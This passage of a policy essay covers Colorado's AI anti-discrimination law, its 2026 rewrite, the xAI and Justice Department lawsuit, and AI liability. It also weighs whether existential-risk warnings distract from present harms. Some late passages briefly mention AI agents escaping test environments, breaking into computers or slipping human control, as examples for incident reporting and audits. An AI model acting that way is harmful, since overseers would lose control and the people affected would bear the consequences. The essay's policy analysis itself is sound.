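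Reasonable care is a standard from negligence law. A company fails it by skipping precautions that a careful company would have taken, not just because harm occurs. The law listed many of these precautions. A deployer needed a programme for managing the risk of discrimination and an impact assessment of its system, repeated every year and within 90 days of any substantial change. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose and data, analyse whether using it risked discrimination, and record what the company had done to address that risk. The developer had to supply the information needed for the assessment, including how it had tested for discrimination. A company that discovered its system had discriminated had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general.

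An employer that skipped the assessment could have faced a penalty even if no applicant suspected discrimination, whereas a lawsuit starts only after a model has rejected people and one of them has come to suspect it.

Employers would also have had to tell applicants about the system before making a decision. An employer that rejected an applicant would have had to give the main reasons, let the applicant correct wrong data, and offer an appeal to a human where technically feasible.

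Colorado's law also gave companies some protection in court. If a company followed the prescribed steps, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also lists a defence for companies that followed a recognised risk framework and took steps to find and correct violations. *Algorithmic Discrimination*, a presentation by the ACLU of Colorado, a civil-liberties group, listed both provisions when it argued that the state's protections were still not robust enough.

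### Two years of objections

Colorado legislators passed the bill four weeks after its introduction. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it "with reservations" on 17 May 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported that the Consumer Technology Association had urged Polis to reject the bill, and that Polis wanted industry and others to help "fine tune" it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

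The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that the Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, called the process "rushed". The association also complained that the definition of AI could describe all software. This was a weak objection to the duty of care, which applied only to systems that influenced important decisions. It also objected that because rejected applicants couldn't know whether discrimination was to blame, they could appeal any decision they disliked. That is true, but hardly anyone could appeal if the law required evidence of discrimination. The work for employers also depends on how many people appeal. If an employer rejected 10,000 applicants a year, 5% of them appealed and each appeal took 20 minutes, one person could review them all in about four weeks.

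Financial and software companies also objected. A week after the signing, trade associations told Polis that the "overwhelming majority" of their concerns remained unaddressed, according to *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024), published by AFSA, a trade group for lenders. In December, the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Workday and IBM, proposed edits to the text of the act (BSA, 2024). IBM had asked Congress for impact assessments and bias tests in 2023 and may not have wanted every change BSA proposed.

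Companies had allies in government. Within a month of signing the law, Polis joined Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, in promising to revise it. But KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers leave Capitol with the clock still ticking on AI law* (2025) reported that the 2025 regular session ended without changes. In August the legislature returned for a special session, mainly to fill an $800 million budget gap. According to Colorado Politics' *Pause new law on artificial intelligence, Colorado mayors urge lawmakers* (2025), the mayors of Denver, Colorado Springs and Aurora asked it to stop the law from taking effect. They feared that the law would drive away jobs and cost millions of dollars to implement.

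Rodriguez proposed a shorter replacement that would have made companies that develop or use AI liable for harm and discrimination. Unions, consumer groups and the ACLU supported it, Colorado Politics (2025) reported. More than 100 companies and organisations hired roughly 150 lobbyists to shape his bill, according to an Axios analysis of state records cited in Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*. Amazon, large health-care companies and a coalition of technology chief executives each hired more than one lobbyist.

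The total doesn't show how many of the 150 opposed the bill. Colorado Sun reporter Jesse Paul said in Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Blitz Over Colorado’s AI Law* that the number wasn't "eye-popping" for Colorado, but that the dispute was unusually bitter. He named Google, Verizon, PayPal and Amazon among the companies with people at the Capitol.

Rodriguez negotiated a set of compromises that fell apart within hours, according to Bzdek's (2025) newspaper column *The big winner of the special session*. Legislators then postponed the law from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Oduro (2025) warned in *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* that the delay gave the industry another session to weaken the law or have it repealed. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, had urged legislators to keep the law's protections.

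### xAI and the Justice Department go to court

On 9 April 2026, xAI sued to block Colorado's AI anti-discrimination law. The company claimed that developers would have to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026) reported xAI's claims that its chatbot, Grok, pursued truth without regard to political correctness and that the law would make it promote the state's opinions on racial justice.

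*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, lists xAI's four constitutional claims against the Colorado law: that it restricts and compels speech, burdens trade between states, uses key terms that are too vague, and violates the guarantee of equal protection. Musk had supported California's SB 1047 two years earlier, so he did not oppose all state regulation of AI.

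The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Three days later, a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and Weiser without deciding whether the law was constitutional. xAI agreed to wait until Colorado had finished writing detailed rules for the law or its replacement before asking for a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban on enforcement. Weiser agreed not to enforce the law or investigate violations until 14 days after the court ruled on that request (Mondaq (2026)). Companies would also escape penalties for any violations before then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

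### Whether avoiding disparate impact requires discrimination

The Justice Department objected to making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact. Suppose an employer has a fixed number of interviews to offer, and its model passes 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants. The employer could close the gap by lowering the pass mark for Black applicants, but some white applicants with higher scores would then lose their interviews because of their race. On the department's argument, the state has pushed the employer to discriminate by race, and the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to require that without an exceptionally strong reason.

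Past Supreme Court decisions offer some support for this. In 2009 the court ruled that New Haven, Connecticut, had broken federal law by discarding the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that the court would sooner or later have to decide whether rules on disparate impact were compatible with equal protection.

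The civil-rights reply is that the employer couldn't lawfully have closed the gap in that way. Since 1991 federal law has prohibited employers from using different pass marks for different races. Colorado's law required reasonable care rather than equal results, and it defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact. If the model marked people down for living in certain postcodes, the employer could remove postcodes from everyone's score. If the gap came from a licence that the job required, the employer could keep the requirement and defend it. The employer has to look at race to find the gap, but that is different from using race to choose whom to interview. The Supreme Court accepted claims of disparate impact in housing in 2015, while warning against racial quotas, so the department was asking for more than the court has granted.

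The Justice Department (2026) had a better point when it complained in its press release that the law permitted discrimination designed to advance "diversity". The law did exempt systems whose sole purpose was to expand a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Such a system might show a job advertisement only to women. The exemption didn't cover systems that chose whom to hire, but the state was still treating some uses of race and sex more leniently than others. Colorado could have deleted the exemption and kept the duty of care.

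xAI's argument about speech was that designing a model is a form of expression. That is more plausible for a chatbot that discusses politics than for software that scores job applicants. Under the 2024 law, a chatbot was a high-risk system only if it made an important decision about someone or was a substantial factor in one, so most of what people ask Grok would have stayed outside the duty of care. Rejecting an applicant is conduct, even if the software expresses the rejection in words. The Supreme Court made a similar point in 2006, when it observed that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring also makes an employer take down a "White Applicants Only" sign, and that this doesn't turn the ban into a law about speech.

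The law did compel some speech directly by requiring developers to publish a statement about how they managed the risk of discrimination. Courts usually give states more freedom to require factual statements about a product than to require opinions. If the case had gone further, whether a risk of discrimination is a fact or an opinion would have been a serious question.

### What Colorado removed and what it kept

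Rodriguez introduced the replacement on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, which amounts to a second delay. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) describes the law as influenced at least in part by the lawsuit. But Polis had convened a working group of technology companies and consumer advocates the previous autumn, and the bill followed many of its recommendations. The lawsuit may have sped up the bill, but most legislators already wanted changes.

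The table compares the 2024 law with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Required of developers and deployers | None |
| Impact assessments and risk programmes | Required of deployers | None |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, though a prominent public notice is enough |
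| Explanation after a rejection | Main reasons and how far AI contributed | The decision and the software's role, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Required | Required, but not for predictions, scores or opinions |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Telling people they are talking to an AI system | Required | No general duty |

Rejected applicants will still learn more than they usually do now, including that software screened them. Companies must also keep records for three years. But each notice covers only the decision about one applicant. If a screening model rejected 70 of 100 Black applicants and 100 of 200 white applicants, all 170 could receive accurate notices without learning that the model rejected Black applicants at a higher rate.

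The new law leaves existing discrimination laws in force and confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under those laws. A court divides the blame between them, and a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended or marketed it. A software company can't use its contract to make the employer liable for the company's own part in the discrimination. These provisions would help an applicant in Colorado with a claim like the one against Workday, but the applicant would have to gather the evidence that an impact assessment might have contained.

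Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before he sues, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, so he will struggle to check many companies. That sum was based on the law requiring 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about two days' work a week.

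Most of the law's duties do not apply to hospitals and other organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except when they hire staff. If one of them uses software to decide who gets financial help with medical bills, it must still explain the software's role.

At the Senate committee's hearing on 5 May, the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association both supported the bill. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, the Consumer Data Industry Association and the American Innovators Network asked for amendments. Consumer Reports, two labour groups and the research institute Data & Society also asked for amendments, presumably in the opposite direction. The ACLU may have supported the bill without preferring its approach, because Weiser had by then agreed not to enforce the old law and the alternative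 to notices and appeals may have looked like no protection at all.

Rodriguez said in Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026) that his bill struck "an appropriate balance". But according to Westword, a Denver newspaper, he told the committee that he wasn't happy with it, and that the 2024 law couldn't withstand the "massive amounts of money" technology companies had spent. Axios' *Biz lobby claims major victories in legislative session* (2026) listed the rewrite among business groups' main wins of the year.

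### The order against state AI laws

The Justice Department's intervention followed from Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025. The order directed the department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and it singled out Colorado's. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous, and threatened states with such laws with the loss of some federal broadband money. Because a president can't repeal a state law by order, the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Congress hadn't passed a statute that overrode state AI laws, which helps explain why the Justice Department relied on equal protection in Colorado.

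Trump's order also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, to explain when that ban overrides state laws that make companies alter a model's truthful output. The FTC issued a proposed statement in July 2026. The theory is that a state makes a developer deceive its customers if it requires the developer to change a truthful answer that would favour one group. A Justice Department official made a similar claim in April, saying that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results".

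This works best for questions with a factual answer. If a customer asks how many people in an occupation are women, a developer shouldn't change the number to satisfy a state. But a hiring score is a prediction, and its accuracy depends on what it is meant to predict. A model that has learned managers' old bias against women may accurately predict whom they would have hired, but its score is a poor guide to who can do the job. Correcting the score for that bias could make it more truthful.

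An FTC policy statement also has limited force, because courts would decide for themselves whether Congress meant a ban on deceptive practices to override state discrimination law. Colorado's new law no longer requires companies to prevent disparate impact, so the FTC has little to object to there, though other states do have such requirements.

### Europe's high-risk rules

European companies also won a delay. Unlike Colorado's new law, the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias. Developers must also make human oversight possible and show that the system is accurate enough for its purpose. The Act lists hiring and credit scoring as high-risk uses.

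OpenAI tried to influence that list before it released ChatGPT. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had sent EU officials a paper in September 2022 arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. Some drafts of the Act might have treated general-purpose models as high-risk because of what customers could do with them. The final Act put them under separate rules instead.

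OpenAI's argument was close to Montgomery's case for regulating uses, and it had some merit. But only the developer can easily examine how it trained the model. A small firm that builds a hiring tool on GPT has to answer for bias that may have come from data it has never seen.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply to hiring and credit systems in August 2026. In July 2025, dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. The EU then postponed the rules for hiring, credit and similar uses by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to August 2028.

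The companies had a practical reason to ask for more time, because the technical standards that would tell developers how to comply were late. But delaying the rules lets European employers use untested screening tools for 16 months longer than legislators had planned, although existing equality and data-protection laws still apply. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models didn't get the same extension, since their duties to assess systemic risks had already taken effect in August 2025.

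### Who is liable for false output

Neither of Colorado's laws would have made a developer liable just because a chatbot invented something. The closest provision is the new law's right to correct personal data. A rejected tenant could correct a record that wrongly listed an eviction, but couldn't demand a correction to the score the software had calculated from it.

People harmed by a false statement about them can sue for defamation. In 2023 ChatGPT generated a false claim for a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in May 2025. The judge noted that OpenAI warned users about errors and that the journalist had not believed the claim. Walters also couldn't show that he had suffered damage or that OpenAI had been negligent.

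This reasoning makes a case hard to win when a sceptical reader catches the mistake, and people are most likely to hear about those cases. The same reasoning would protect a company less if the false statement cost someone business. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google, saying it had lost customers because an AI-generated summary wrongly stated that the state's attorney general was suing it. Some disputes end without a ruling. In 2025, Meta settled with the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, whom its chatbot had falsely linked to the attack on the US Capitol, and hired him as an adviser on political bias in AI.

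People can also challenge false output under European data-protection law, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate. In 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. He had received ChatGPT output that falsely described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his children, alongside true details about his family and home town.

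Training spreads what a model learns across billions of numbers, so the developer can't find and edit a sentence about Holmen to correct such an error. It can instead block answers about him, let the model search for current information, or retrain it. In an earlier complaint about a wrong date of birth, noyb said OpenAI had told the person it could block the data but not correct it. If regulators applied the accuracy rule strictly, developers might have to change how their models answer questions about people, which would go much further than paying damages in one lawsuit.

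Courts punish lawyers who submit invented cases. In the 2023 New York case, the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. A California appeals court fined another lawyer $10,000 in 2025 after finding that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. These penalties are fair because lawyers have a duty to check what they file. But the penalties give the company that built the model little reason to improve it, except that lawyers may choose a more reliable competitor.

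Consumer law puts more of the cost on businesses. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected that in 2024 and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars. The airline paid because it was the business using the chatbot, so a developer might bear some of the cost only if its customers demanded a better product or a contract that shared the losses.

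Regulators can also act when a developer exaggerates its product's accuracy. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI for summarising patients' records and had advertised an extremely low rate of hallucination. He alleged that its figures were probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures. Under this approach, a company can still sell an unreliable product if it is honest about the error rate.

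In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Courts could have presumed, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output, which would have most helped people who can't inspect a model. Industry groups opposed the directive, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

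### Where employment rules advanced

Illinois passed a law on AI in employment three months after Colorado did, and has not repealed it. Since 1 January 2026, the state has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group. Employers also can't use postcodes as a substitute for a protected trait, and they must tell workers and applicants when they use AI for these decisions.

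Illinois added these rules to its existing human rights law, so people can file a complaint with the state and then sue. The law doesn't require impact assessments and puts its duties on employers rather than software developers, which probably gave technology companies less reason to fight it. Yet it is stricter on disparate impact than the law Colorado ended up with. The Justice Department's equal protection argument would also apply to Illinois, so Colorado's repeal of its own duty hasn't settled the constitutional question.

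A rule that takes effect can still achieve little. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent bias audit and publish the results, including the ratio between groups' selection rates. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but employers could also decide for themselves that the law didn't cover their software, and outsiders had no way to check.

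California moved more gradually. Regulations that took effect in October 2025 confirmed that the state's employment discrimination law applies to automated systems and required employers to keep the relevant data for four years. The regulations do not require bias tests, but an employer accused of discrimination can point to tests it carried out, and a lack of tests can count against it.

The same month, Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or fire workers. The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed it, and Newsom thought it was too broad. In 2026 California banned firing decisions made by AI alone.

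How much such a ban protects workers depends on what counts as a human decision. A manager who approves 100 recommended dismissals in an hour spends an average of 36 seconds on each. Colorado's new law addresses this problem by requiring that a human reviewer be trained, have authority to overrule the software, have access to the main evidence, and not simply accept the software's answer. But the law requires this review only when a rejected person asks for it and the company can provide it at a reasonable cost.

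## Whether attention to one risk comes at the expense of the other

By the autumn of 2026, legislators in California, New York and Illinois had passed bills on catastrophic risk, while Colorado had dropped its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Critics had argued since 2023 that warnings about extinction would draw attention away from present harms. These events fit their argument, but they don't show that concern about one risk caused the neglect of the other.

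### The distraction argument

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of DAIR and Emily Bender argued that AI companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They wanted regulators to focus on wrongful arrests, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues had already written that the hype in the letter calling for an AI pause "steers the discourse" towards imagined risks, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

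The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that narratives about AGI, competition between nations and the inevitability of innovation obscure harm and market concentration, according to a summary of its *Artificial Power* (2025). *The AGI Mythology*, also from the institute, adds that people who promote AI and people who warn of extinction both support the belief in AI's "supreme capabilities".

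Sarah Shoker, the former OpenAI team leader, thought the 2026 warnings had drawn attention away from other problems. She told the Associated Press that Silicon Valley was more comfortable discussing unproven threats than data centres' effects on the environment, hacking incidents, mass surveillance and the use of AI in war.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned complaints like these into a formal argument. Slightly simplified, it runs:

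1. Talk of existential risk increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets AI companies direct public discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
5. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

The conclusion is that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the team includes someone with a side in the dispute.

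### How well the premises hold up

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that warnings of extinction caused the increase. They think ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then caused more people to worry. ChatGPT came out months before the pause letter, which fits this explanation.

Technology executives clearly have a lot of influence over AI policy, but Swoboda and colleagues attribute it to their money and position. Tobacco and energy executives had similar influence while playing down risks. The claim about self-regulation has more support. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, told the Associated Press that the companies weren't asking for more oversight from that agency but were promising to set their own audit terms and choose their own evaluators. His criticism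 is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had asked Congress in June to make testing by the agency compulsory.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies steer discussion towards the future. They point out that Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" in 2024 and took the feature offline. But this example proves little, because a company will apologise for a scandal even if it would rather talk about something else. Amodei's warning in September 2026 is a better reply to Shoker. She listed hacking among the neglected subjects, but his warning drew attention to it by using the attack on Hugging Face as its main example.

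The evidence from California's 2024 legislation is now out of date. Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047 that year, but he signed SB 53 a year later. Legislators have since paid more attention to advanced models, but that doesn't mean they took time from work on discrimination. The main objections to Colorado's law, such as its cost and its effect on free speech, were unrelated to extinction.

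The final premise assumes that attention is limited and that attention to extinction reduces the amount available for present harms. The first assumption is true, but the second may not be. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings on AI one year, all about present harms, and 20 the next year, of which eight are about catastrophe. The share of hearings devoted to present harms has fallen from 100% to 60%, but their number has risen from ten to 12, so someone could use the same committee to argue either side.

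Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, a developer might reduce bias by cleaning a model's training data, but someone worried about loss of control might consider that work useless for preventing it.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a stronger version of the argument. They take long-term risks seriously, but object to multiplying a small chance of extinction by an almost infinite number of future lives. No present harm can come first under that method, so they think "one framework is designed to override the other".

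This is a good objection to a strict longtermist, but it has less force against someone like Hubinger, whose estimate is alarming even without counting future generations. Loi and colleagues also give longtermists a reason to care about present harms. They describe a chain in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weaker democracies fail to cooperate, and governments then can't deal with existential threats.

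### What alarming headlines do to public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

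In each experiment, three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, one about immediate risks and one about AI's benefits. A fourth group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would react to the content and not to differences in style.

Participants in February rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in May rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be, and those in June rated all three. Headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate risks.

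| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment and scale | Change | Statistically clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Capability | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| Impact | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

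The correction matters because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by luck.

Only one of the seven results suggests that attention to extinction distracts from immediate risks. In May, people who had read about extinction expected immediate risks to have a smaller impact, but after correction this result missed the threshold for statistical significance by a tenth of a percentage point. The larger June experiment did not replicate it. The published June figures imply a range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, which is consistent with a small fall but not one as large as in May. The comparison is imperfect because half of the May participants were British.

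In June, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact if they happened.

These experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people stop caring about bias, but they can't show what months of such coverage would do. The ratings also let participants score both risks highly, whereas a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi had some participants rank the risks as well, but they based their test of distraction on the ratings.

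Most importantly, the participants weren't legislators. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the result doesn't show what happens to official agendas, funding or regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

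### Money, hearings and institutions

Grants for work on present harms grew after the extinction statement. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms but gave no timetable.

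Loi and colleagues point to larger sums for AI safety, including $336 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. These sums support their complaint that the field gets "outsized resources", but not the claim that it took the money from anyone else. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. If it hadn't spent the money on AI safety, it might have spent it on malaria nets rather than tests for biased software.

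The distraction argument is stronger for public institutions, because a government decides what each one may work on. After the UK's AI Security Institute ruled out work on bias, it backed the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on controlling advanced AI. Applicants can't use that money to study discrimination. But the institute's new focus also includes fraud and other crime, and the government might not have funded work on bias anyway.

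Loi and colleagues also trace influence through staff. In 2022 a fellowship from Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's forums on AI. Yet only one of the nine forums in 2023 was about doomsday scenarios, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and interference in elections. These bills are evidence that the issues interested them, but weaker evidence that they were willing to fight for them, because introducing a bill takes little effort.

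At the Bletchley summit, by contrast, three of the four discussions of risk covered misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. Swoboda and colleagues defend this focus, arguing that international meetings should deal with global problems, much as climate summits put warming ahead of local air pollution. That is reasonable for a single meeting, but discrimination may also cross borders, since employers in many countries may use the same hiring software.

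The EU's Code of Practice is probably the clearest case of one risk being displaced by others. Its drafters dropped discrimination from the main list of systemic risks. The AI Act's separate rules on bias in hiring software could have made up for this, but the EU postponed them. The delay probably had more to do with late standards and lobbying than with fear of extinction, but the duties on systemic risk still took effect on time.

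Media coverage is harder to judge. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines as evidence that alarming stories about AI often take up existential themes. Such stories could replace articles about discrimination or about something else, and counting them doesn't show which.

### The same complaint in reverse

Some people who fear catastrophe think attention to present harms distracts from existential risk. Bristow and colleagues report that these people worry that dealing only with algorithmic harms would be like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. The forum post *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues* collects replies arguing that governments already have laws against many current harms but few rules for threats of extinction, which take more work to prepare for. The replies add that governments may also have less time to prepare for these threats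 if AI improves suddenly.

The claim that existing laws already cover discrimination is less convincing than it first appears, since applicants can rarely tell that biased software rejected them. The argument about time is stronger. An agency can wait until next year to start testing hiring tools, although this harms the people the tools reject in the meantime, but if it waits to train evaluators until an AI agent has escaped, it will be too late to prevent the escape.

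The best evidence for this reverse complaint is Newsom's veto of SB 1047, which he defended partly with an argument associated with present harms. But the same argument applied to SB 53, which he signed, so it probably wasn't why he vetoed the earlier bill.

Shoker thinks the companies' warnings distract governments from military AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and leads an AI safety group, thinks they distract governments from stopping a catastrophe. He told the Associated Press that the warnings were a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will for action. Both could be right if the warnings produce speeches and voluntary accords but no binding rules.

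### Measures that could serve both aims

Many people reject the choice between addressing existential risk and addressing present harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a philosopher's reply to a Nature editorial that dismissed talk of an AI "doomsday", asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* is sceptical about superintelligence but argues that work on present concerns, including military misuse, would also reduce longer-term dangers. For example, a flawed, unintelligent system connected to nuclear weapons could kill millions.

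Swoboda and colleagues agree that reducing human error and recklessness would prevent many AI disasters, but they doubt that it would be enough, because learning which errors matter most may require studying extreme scenarios. Both sides could support four measures, though much depends on the details of each.

Incident reporting is useful for both kinds of risk, but legislators have to decide what counts as an incident. When an agent breaks into another company's computers, the developer can report what happened and when. A biased screening model may cause no single event to report, because each rejection looks ordinary and the pattern appears only when someone compares the results by group. To cover both, a law would need to require reports of events, such as an escape from a test environment, and statistics, such as a selection ratio below 0.8. A threshold that counts only mass casualties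 or enormous damage, like the one in Anthropic's draft bill, would exclude the screening model.

The aims also conflict over what to disclose. A regulator may need to keep a security flaw secret until the developer has fixed it, but rejected applicants need to know about discrimination before they can sue over it.

Independent audits might also address both risks. An essay in TIME argued that audits had already uncovered bias in facial recognition and could catch future systems that undermine human control or copy themselves. However, auditors checking for loss of control need access to the developer's lab, preferably before a system is released, whereas those checking for discrimination need the results of an employer's use of it.

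Suppose a model scores 100 white and 100 Black applicants. One employer sets a low pass mark, which 90 white and 85 Black applicants reach, so the ratio of Black to white pass rates is 0.94. Another employer sets a high pass mark, which 20 white and 12 Black applicants reach, so the ratio is 0.6. Both employers use the same model and the same scores, so an auditor who visited only the developer could miss the problem at the second employer.

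Liability can cover any harm that a victim can prove, so lawmakers don't need to list the risks it covers. It works best when the company can afford to pay. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion takes a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $100 million. The same developer could pay the full $2 billion lost by the 100,000 wrongly rejected applicants in the earlier example, if they could prove discrimination. Liability therefore needs support from other rules that help prevent the largest disasters and give victims of discrimination access to evidence.

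Whistleblower protection could help with almost any harm that a company hides. Swoboda and colleagues recount that in 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that restrictive agreements kept staff from warning regulators about risks. Such an agreement could keep an engineer from reporting a biased model as easily as a dangerous one.

The conflict is over which whistleblowers the law protects. SB 53 protects certain employees who report either a danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. An engineer who discovered that a model marked down disabled applicants would have to rely on California's general protections for people who report lawbreaking. Those may well be enough when the discrimination is clearly illegal, but they are less certain to apply when the engineer has only a worrying test result. A law could avoid this problem by protecting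 reports of any serious harm, whatever its cause.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed a way for the two sides to cooperate without settling their dispute. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a measure and leave aside their reasons for wanting it. They recommended this approach when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. One precedent they cited is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries with very different philosophies adopted.

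They suggested four areas for such agreements:

- norms for publishing AI research that people could misuse
- international rules on military AI
- protection of public debate from disinformation
- limits on surveillance and on hidden attempts to shape what people believe

Military AI includes both Shoker's example of AI that already kills people and a future armed system that escapes human control. A civil-rights group and a longtermist could support the same limits on mass surveillance, the group because police use it against minorities and the longtermist because they might fear that a dictatorship could use it to stay in power forever.

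Stix and Maas also drew on the history of other technologies. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers reduced their field to a caricature, and Stix and Maas think the researchers lost a chance to influence policy as a result. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed on specific goals, and their work helped lead to a 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. These are only a few cases, and the scientists didn't face companies with billions of dollars invested in the outcome. But a similar approach has had some success in AI. A 2023 working group from several disciplines and sectors agreed that present harms and uncertain future hazards both deserved urgent attention, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

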